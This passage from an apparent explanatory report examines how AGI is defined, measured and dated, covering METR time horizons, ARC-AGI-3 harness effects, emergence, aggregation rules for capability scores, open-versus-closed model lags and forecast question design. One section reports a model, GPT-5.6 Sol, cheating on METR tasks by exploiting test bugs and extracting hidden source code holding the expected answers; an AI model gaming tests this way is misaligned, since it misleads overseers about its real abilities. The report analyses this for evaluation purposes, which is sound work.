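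The next result didn't fit the formula either. A chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reaching a time horizon of four hours at 80% success in early 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, the formula would have predicted that for about December. METR had changed its tasks in between, which may explain some of the difference but probably not most of it.

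Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time averaged over both ranges may be too short for the harder range that Opus 4.5's successors faced, though Mythos Preview got through it quickly.

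Growth may also have sped up. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. If the growth of time horizons at other companies sped up as much, the 14-month gap would shrink to seven months. The researchers measured a general index of capability, though, so the speedup may not apply to time horizons.

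The measurements are uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about 3.5 doublings, or another 14 months. When METR (2026) released its larger set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how such gaps in the human data could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or nearly five months, in either direction.

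METR can reduce this uncertainty by adding tasks and timing more people, much as the Air Force narrowed the date of the Soviet test by analysing more debris. But more timing will not show whether 50% or 80% is the right standard. A programmer who checks every result may find 50% enough, but a company that wants to let the model work on its payment system unsupervised would presumably want far more than 80%.

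Naam thinks the whole scale misleads, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and real work doesn't. By Naam's estimate, models inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes respectively, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. The formula turns a factor of 33 into five doublings, or about 20 months, but it applies only if both measures grow at the same rate. By Naam's account, OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so real work may not catch up in 20 months, and the gap could keep widening.

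### How to score a model that cheats

Even with the success rate fixed, METR sometimes has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR (2026) means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR worked out the 50% horizon in three ways:

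| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Later than the first row, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 10.6 months |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 18 months |

The last column uses the formula to show how many months a model that scored 11.3 hours would be behind one that scored 71 or 270, if horizons kept doubling steadily. METR warns that none of its three figures is a robust measurement of the model's abilities, and that its tasks don't give reliable readings above 16 hours. So the 18 months illustrate how much the estimated lag depends on the scoring rule, and should not be used as a forecast. METR judged from other scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

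METR's usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a model can do a programmer's job, because a programmer who copied the answer would not have done the job. Someone worried about what the model could do to a computer network might reasonably see the cheating as a skill. The two could agree about what happened in every run and still date the milestone differently.

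### One model, two scores on the same day

A score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of simple games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference lies mainly in what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. OpenAI's set-up uses features built for its own models, which also preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in OpenAI's. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number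 came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

The same two features had also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described in July. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard set-up. Much of the apparent leap between the two models came from a change of software.

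If the milestone is 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra had reached it with its maker's own tools but not in the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms. The formula can't convert the difference between the two scores into months, because a percentage cannot keep doubling and the scores don't lie on one trend. One would have to wait until some model passed 90% in the standard set-up and count the months. ARC Prize now reports scores from both set-ups, and did not treat either of Astra's as proof of AGI.

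### Whether a capability can jump

The choice of threshold affects the date because measured capability takes time to rise from the lowest level people would accept as AGI to the highest. If one new model crossed that whole range at once, everyone would give the same date.

Some results do look like this. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, succeeded on every run it finished. Astra was therefore the first to pass, whether the standard was one success or success every time.

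But a test like this may hide gradual progress. Suppose a task has 30 steps, the model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same and independent at each step. Its chance of finishing is then the chance per step multiplied by itself 30 times:

| Success at each step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
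| 99% | 90% | 74% |

Scoring each step shows the model improving steadily, but someone who sees only whether it finished all 30 steps will see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden arrival.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. In the arithmetic tasks, for example, answers earned credit only if every digit was right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the sudden gains in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing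 scoring methods. The researchers could also make ordinary image-recognition models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

Wei answered that people often want the harsh metric. Someone who asks for a sum wants the right number, and an answer with most of the digits right is no use. Du and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On some tasks, they found no improvement until a model's predictions reached a certain quality, even with smooth metrics. So the choice of metric probably explains many of the early jumps, but not all.

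Wei's point is more useful for dating, because an all-or-nothing test can narrow the range of dates. In the 30-step example, the model goes from finishing one time in five to three times in four while its success rate at each step rises by only four percentage points, so two people with quite different thresholds would name nearly the same month. But that month depends on the choice of 30 steps. A model has an even chance of finishing ten steps when it gets each one right 93% of the time, but it needs nearly 98% for thirty. The all-or-nothing test mostly moves the argument from how often a model must succeed to how long the task should be.

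Whether something counts as a jump also depends on what one treats as an equal step. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. A threshold date can still hold, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a new scale that keeps this order doesn't change which model first beat a given one. But a new scale can change the size of the gaps between scores, and so whether the latest model looks like a "leap".

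The argument over Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to tell a jump from faster growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could believe that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old rate, but that adding the company's unreleased models rules this out and points to acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of the same models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast fits quite well too. Outsiders can do little to settle the question, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative.

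### The bomb as a jump

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a sudden leap in technology, and in explosive power per unit of weight it was one. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the leap at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

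An analyst in 1945 who tracked only the price of explosive energy might have seen nothing unusual. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* estimates that an early 200-kiloton weapon cost about $25 million to make, excluding development, and that the same energy in TNT cost about $21 million. The comparison is rough, because information on the price of older explosives is scarce and a conventional bomb costs more than the explosive inside it.

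One participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, nevertheless thinks the case for a real leap is stronger than for any other technology. Physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, and the nuclear kind holds far more for its weight than the chemical kind, which matters a great deal in a weapon. Cost per kiloton is a fair measure, but it wasn't what mattered to a bomber crew or a city. Whichever measure is used, the first nuclear explosion happened in July 1945.

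Grace points out that people who compare AI with the bomb often have a different leap in mind, the one inside a nuclear pile. As engineers add fissile material, the pile goes from almost inert to extremely reactive when each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. If AI that helps to build better AI has a comparable point, past which each round of improvement leads to a bigger one, that point would be a natural threshold, unlike one that people choose, such as 80% on a benchmark.

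The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may be a sign of such feedback, since METR attributed most of it to help from AI models. But Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Such a point might also be hard to see at the time, because a reaction grows slowly just past it. Observers would probably have to find the date afterwards from the shape of a curve, and they could disagree about it much as Zvi and dprkay do about Mythos.

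## Who is ahead when capability has many dimensions

A definition of AGI turns a model's scores on a list of abilities into a yes or a no. Definitions can combine the same scores differently, much as one examiner may average a student's exam papers while another fails anyone who does badly on a single one. The same model can therefore count as AGI under one definition and not under another. When rivals build the models, the two definitions may also give different answers about who got there first.

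### What definitions of AGI measure

In a 2025 essay on their site AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they rest on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled tests. They think each kind has a fatal flaw.

On an impact definition, AGI might arrive when AI outperforms people at most of the economy's work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this would be a momentous change, but no laboratory test of a model could establish it, because it also depends on the world outside the model. In their example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, and they expect that people won't. So if an American and a Chinese company released equally good models on the same day, the country whose firms and hospitals adopted them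 faster would reach AGI first, possibly by years.

Definitions of AGI based on a system's internals require it to understand, reason or learn as people do. This is hard to observe, so researchers use behaviour as a proxy. The best-known example is Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a person exchanges messages with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Narayanan and Kapoor think it always turns out that engineers can build systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internals the testers hoped for.

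Most definitions of AGI rest on behaviour, usually benchmark scores. The known flaw is that companies then aim at the benchmark, and may build a model that scores well on it without being much use. But an assessor can at least give two rivals' models the same tests on the same day, which nobody can do with the other kinds of definition.

### OpenAI's Charter

The best-known definition of AGI dates from April 2018, when OpenAI's new charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018).

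People disagree about whether the Charter defines AGI by what a system can do or by what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the definition as a claim about impact. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, praise it for focusing on performance regardless of mechanism, but object that a system may have to be in use before it has any economic value. Suppose a model could do most paid work, but regulators and wary customers kept it out of most workplaces. It would be AGI if the Charter is about capability, but not if it is about impact. The Charter also doesn't specify whether "most" counts jobs, hours or wages, or whether the model has to beat the average worker or the best one.

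One version of the definition is much easier to check. According to a report by The Information, cited in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that can reach $100 billion in profits. If the standard were profits already made, an accountant could identify the quarter when a company met it, much as the Air Force identified the week of the Soviet test. But that date would mark a level of profit rather than of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and a company that gave its models away might never reach the figure however good they were.

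### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a system on how well and how broadly it performs. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one matches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. They compare systems with people who have the skill in question, so they judge a system's written English against that of fluent, literate adults.

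"Levels of AGI" rates a system's general ability by the level at which it performs most cognitive tasks. The system doesn't need a body, and its maker doesn't need to have released it. As of September 2023, the paper placed ChatGPT and its competitors at "Emerging AGI", roughly the level of an unskilled person or somewhat better, and listed no systems at the higher general levels. It suggests that "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

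The word "most" is again difficult to apply, because somebody has to list and count the cognitive tasks, and the count depends on how finely they are divided. A model that is good at three abilities out of four passes, but if we split the fourth into four separate tasks, the same model is good at only three out of seven and fails. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which builds on their levels, found in 2026 that existing tests still did not cover the full range of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

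Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel make a different objection, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The 2023 scheme classes every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. This describes partly general systems better, but anyone who wants a date for AGI now has to choose a degree of generality as well as a level of performance.

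### A definition with a score

Hendrycks and colleagues give the most explicit definition of AGI, as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide which abilities that includes, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores tend to go together.

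From this map they take ten broad abilities, worth 10% each, and divide each into narrower skills with their own tests, many adapted from tests for people. A grader works through the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and adds up the points. A total of 100% means AGI. Here are the scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability (out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
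| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Later models may have different profiles, but these two show how uneven a profile can be. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, which includes recalling what a user said yesterday. Developers partly hide this gap by feeding the model very long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and don't count them as memory, but an employer who only wants the work done might accept them.

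"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that equal weights are one option among many. A model could score 90% in total with nothing for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so the paper recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total. It also notes that different graders may arrive at different scores.

The weights matter less for deciding whether a model is AGI than for calculating its percentage. If AGI means 100%, a model has to pass every test, however the points are divided. Failing even a one-point speed test, such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, would rule it out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this strict rule and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass, because they would have to match people across the whole profile. It also notes that the definition leaves unclear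 whether a model may rely on prompting. Someone who describes GPT-5 as 57% of the way to AGI is using a different rule, in which strength in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory.

### Two rivals, two winners

Suppose assessors test two rivals on four abilities and agree on every score. Rival A gets 98, 95, 80 and 45. Rival B gets 75, 74, 72 and 71.

If AGI requires at least 70 on every ability, B has reached it and A has not, because A scored 45 on one ability. If AGI requires an average of at least 75, A has reached it with 79.5, but B has not, with 73. Each rival can therefore correctly claim to be first under its own rule.

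Changing the weights of the abilities can also reverse the order. A has the higher average with equal weights, but B does if the fourth ability counts for more than 40% of the total and the others share the rest equally. An assessor could reasonably choose such a weight if they think the fourth ability matters most, perhaps because it is the ability to notice one's own mistakes.

The average and the lowest score are two ends of a range. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, fills in the middle with a family of averages that depend on a number p:

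M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + ... + sn^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s1 to sn are the scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. Near 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. For the two rivals:

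| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 79.5 | 73.0 | A |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 76.1 | 73.0 | A |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 72.1 | 73.0 | B |
| Lowest score | 45 | 71 | B |

Fourati thinks a definition of general intelligence should be fairly strict, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory, so a model that is very weak at one thing may be unable to use its strengths. He suggests averaging the results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-5 then scores 24%, compared with 58% on the ordinary average, which is one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give.

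This is a reasonable argument against the ordinary average, but the stricter rules are partly arbitrary too. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and the geometric mean of any profile with a zero in it is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with about a millionth of full marks. Had he used 1% of full marks, the same profile would have scored about 39%.

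Real models can change places in the same way. Fourati reprints scores on 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, which also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 beats Claude on 13 of the 17 and has the higher average, 58.2 to 56.5. Claude leads on the harmonic mean, about 17 to 11, mainly because of two tests. On a test of finding things on a computer screen, Claude scored 36.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5. On a set of very hard math contest problems, Claude scored 1.6 and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0. Neither model could really do those problems, so it would be odd to use them to decide who is ahead, but ranking models by their lowest score does that.

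At least one company has made a promise that depends on who is ahead. OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. If OpenAI had A's profile and the other project had B's, people at the two organisations could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the promise applied.

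### What does not depend on the rule

Some comparisons come out the same under almost any definition. Suppose a third rival, C, scores 80, 78, 76 and 75, which is higher than B on every ability. Then C passes any test of AGI that B passes, as long as a higher score never counts against a model:

1. Suppose B's scores satisfy the rule.
2. Raise them one at a time until they equal C's. Each change is an increase, so none of them can turn a yes into a no.
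3. So C's scores satisfy the rule too.

If C has always been ahead of B on every ability, B cannot have reached AGI before C, however AGI is defined. An assessor can know this without knowing when either reached AGI, or whether either has.

Only a strange rule would break the condition in step 2. For example, if AGI required a model's best and worst scores to be within ten points of each other, a model could stop qualifying as AGI by getting better at mathematics. Fourati's measure gives lower results for uneven scores but still meets the condition, because raising a score never lowers any of his averages.

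A model that leads on 17 benchmarks may not lead on 50, because each added ability gives a rival another chance to win. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17 benchmarks Google chose for the comparison, as one would expect when a company replaces its own model. It beat GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 16 of them. The exception was a programming benchmark on which Claude scored 77.2 and Gemini 76.2, so someone who cared only about that benchmark could still rank Claude first.

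When neither rival leads on everything, an assessor can still compare them ability by ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments do this. It argues that because capabilities will not all emerge at once, there is "no clear finish line" for AGI, and policy should track three dangerous capabilities separately: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think that an AI able to wage cyberwarfare or engineer a pandemic could come before or after AGI as they define it.

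### Months behind

On a single scale, one can often say how far behind a rival is without choosing a threshold. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level and the rival reaching the same level.

Suppose the leader scores 60 today and the rival 50, and both gain 2.5 points a month. The rival reaches 60 in four months. The leader reaches 80 in eight months and the rival in twelve, again four months later. People who put AGI at 60, 80 or 100 disagree about its date by as much as 16 months, but all agree that the rival is four months behind. The lag is also the same at every threshold for measures that double. A rival whose time horizon is half the leader's is one doubling time behind, provided both keep doubling at the same pace.

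This stops working if the rivals improve at different speeds. Suppose the rival gains only 2 points a month:

| Threshold | Leader arrives | Rival arrives at 2.5 points a month | Rival arrives at 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Today | 4 months | 5 months |
| 80 | 8 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 100 | 16 months | 20 months | 25 months |

The slower rival's lag is five, seven or nine months depending on the threshold, so the forecaster again has to argue about what AGI means. Lags also change when both rivals speed up together. If both started gaining five points a month, the lag would fall from four months to two while the gap stayed at ten points.

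A time lag has an advantage over a gap in points. Like a threshold date, it depends only on the order of the scores, so unequal steps on the scale don't affect it.

### Estimates of the lag

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

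The lag is longer on some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, when the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. An assessor who is asked for one number therefore has to decide how much weight to give each ability, which is the same problem as with A and B.

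Lags have also varied over time. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML, open models took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length. Only four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a capable open model of the same type, although that model did not fully catch up.

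*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with 51 points on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time had 60. The 3.4 months is the time since a closed model scored 51, not the time Z.ai will need to reach 60. The two are equal only if Z.ai improves as fast as the closed models did. An estimate made on the day a model comes out also gives the smallest lag, which then grows until a better open model appears. If none had appeared for another five months, the lag would have grown to 8.4 months.

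Companies may also train on material that resembles public tests, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. If makers of open models did this more than makers of closed models, the published lags would be too short.

The gap between open and closed models is also different from the gap between China and the United States. The open model that eventually matched GPT-4 on WeirdML was Llama-3-405B, from the American company Meta, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind the leading American ones. Their estimate compares the right rivals, but they named no scale for measuring capability, so nobody could check the figure.

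### When a company has the model

The Soviet state built the bomb and owned it, so "the Soviet Union has the bomb" was clear enough. Companies build most advanced AI models. Suppose a company in Hangzhou develops a model that passes whatever test of AGI the assessors have agreed on. China might be said to have AGI from any of these dates:

- March, when the company finishes training the model and a few hundred employees can use it.
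- June, when it starts selling access to customers.
- September, when the Chinese government gets a copy and runs it on its own computers.
- December, when the company publishes the weights.

Outsiders normally see only the June date, because benchmarks mostly test publicly available models. This also affects the lag. Suppose Chinese models match American ones four months after release, but American companies test their models internally for five months before releasing them, while Chinese companies release theirs at once. The real lag is then nine months. The March date exists, like the day Israel's first weapon was ready, and company records could one day reveal it. Jasmine Sun, who writes jasmi.news, expects some company to declare that it has AGI, and thinks people will argue more fiercely about the claim if the company keeps the model to itself or keeps its weights closed.

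Defence planners would probably care most about September. A state can use a bomb it builds itself, but whether it can use a company's model depends on the law, the company's willingness, and whether the model runs on computers the state controls. A company's loyalties may also cross national borders. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival project depends on the project's values and doesn't specify its country.

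The question of who is ahead changes in December, because publishing the weights gives the Chinese model to everyone, including the United States and countries without a single AI company. Publishing a bomb design would not have this effect, since a state would still need plutonium or enriched uranium. Anyone who downloads the weights has the whole trained model, although serving it to millions of people takes a great many chips. If countries are compared by the models they can get, any country with enough chips is no further behind than the best open-weight model, which was about four months behind on Epoch AI's general index in May 2026.

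Countries differ more in how they use AI models than in how well they build them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, because hundreds of thousands of specialists work in private companies that cannot keep secrets on that scale. They expect businesses and public services to take decades to adopt AI, and in 2025 they judged that China was well behind the United States in the things that help adoption, such as cloud computing and workforce training. If they are right, China could be years behind in using AI while only a few months behind in building it.

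## Writing and settling forecast questions about AGI

An official looking back at the company in Hangzhou can compare its four dates and choose one, but a forecaster has to give a probability years earlier, without knowing which of those dates, or which definition of AGI, someone will use to judge the forecast. Forecasting sites try to prevent this uncertainty by publishing resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question, before anyone makes a forecast.

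### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear. A question passes if someone who knew every future fact, including every measurement made and every document written, could answer it without asking what it means.

Suppose someone had asked in 1948 whether the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb by 1953. "By 1953" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, but the answer is yes either way, because the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The question of whether it would test a hydrogen bomb by the end of 1953 is harder to settle. Even someone who knew every detail of the design of the device tested in August 1953 would still have to ask whether it counts as a hydrogen bomb.

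Someone who knew how every Chinese model would do on every test, what each company would earn and which ministries would use which systems still couldn't say whether China will reach AGI by 2030. She would first need to ask which definition of AGI to apply, which of the four dates for a company's model counts as China's, and whether "by 2030" means by the start or the end of that year.

Loose wording in a forecast question does no harm if the outcome is clear. If Chinese models in 2030 still needed help with most office work, or were running whole companies unaided, nearly everyone would agree on whether China had AGI. But many forecasters expect something in between, and then the answer would depend on the definition.

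A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be unusable. The clairvoyant could say at once whether Israel had assembled a nuclear weapon by the end of 1969, but no forecasting site could settle that question today. A usable question must have a clear meaning and depend on evidence that ordinary people will have when it closes. The need for such evidence causes most of the compromises in questions about AGI.

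### What an unclear question does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, thinks there is a 60% chance that China will reach AGI by 2030 if AGI means passing a certain set of exams. She gives only 10% if it means doing nearly all office work without supervision. Nobody has told her which reading the judges will use, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Her chance that the judges will say yes is

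0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Ana's arithmetic is correct, and 35% is an honest forecast of how the judges will rule. But it isn't her estimate of either thing that China might do. She should give 60% to an official worried about the exams and 10% to one worried about office work.

The ambiguity also costs Ana points. Sites often score a forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. If the real chance is p and the forecaster reports f, the score to expect is

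p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The second part is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the real chance. For Ana it is 0.25², or 0.0625, under either reading. If her estimates are right, her expected score worsens from 0.24 to about 0.30 under the exam reading and from 0.09 to about 0.15 under the office reading.

Readers can easily misunderstand such figures when several people forecast:

| Forecaster | Chance if AGI means the exams | Chance if AGI means office work | Chance that the judges choose the exams | Reported forecast |
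|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Carla | 60% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Dan | 40% | 30% | 50% | 35% |

Ana, Ben and Carla agree completely about China, yet their forecasts range from 20% to 50%. Dan disagrees with Ana about China but reports the same number. If the question's author posts a comment that makes Ana 75% sure of the exam reading, her forecast rises to 47.5%. Someone watching only the chart may then conclude that Chinese AI is speeding up.

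The obvious remedy is to ask two questions, so that a forecaster can give 60% for one and 10% for the other, but each question then needs a criterion that judges can check. Writers of AGI questions and contracts have used lists of tests, expert votes, company declarations and the amount of computation that went into a model.

### A list of tests

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks the users of Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts into one, to name a date. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had AGI itself in the title. To count, a single "unified" software system must meet four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

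1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as one called Winogrande, or on a comparable set on which people score at least 90%. The items turn on common sense. In "the vase didn't fit in the box because it was too small", for example, the reader has to work out that "it" is the box.
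3. It does as well as the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system sees only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. It learns the Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the picture and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

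"Unified" means the system can, for instance, explain how it solved an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. The rule is meant to stop a company from bundling four separate programs and calling them one system.

These criteria are far clearer than "AGI". Anyone who doubts that a system qualifies can point to the criterion it fails, and the 24-room requirement leaves little to dispute. The clairvoyant would still have to ask what "reliably" and "robust" mean. A different Metaculus question, about a long Turing test, replaces "reliably" with numbers: at least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, half the judges need only rate the AI as more human than one of them. That rule is exact, but easier to satisfy than most people would guess from the words "passes the Turing test".

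A test named in a forecast question can also be discontinued. Nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, whose author had to reconstruct its format from archived web pages. It was last held in 2019, in a very different form. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous a month later. For the AGI question, the site's administrators have said that they take the silver medal to imply reasonably well-informed judges who try to catch the machine out. This keeps the question usable, but forecasters are now predicting the result of a contest that exists only in the administrators' description.

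The SAT criterion looks the most objective but may be the hardest to check. Companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and rarely disclose all of it, so outsiders can't count the SAT exams in the training data. A strict judge might therefore conclude that no current model qualifies. The College Board has also replaced the paper exam with a digital one.

Someone also has to run the tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed AI had met three of the four criteria. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. Even if he is right about each result, the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. Later models could probably match all three results, but someone would have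 to demonstrate it. Companies competing to sell programming tools have little reason to spend money testing their models on a 1984 video game.

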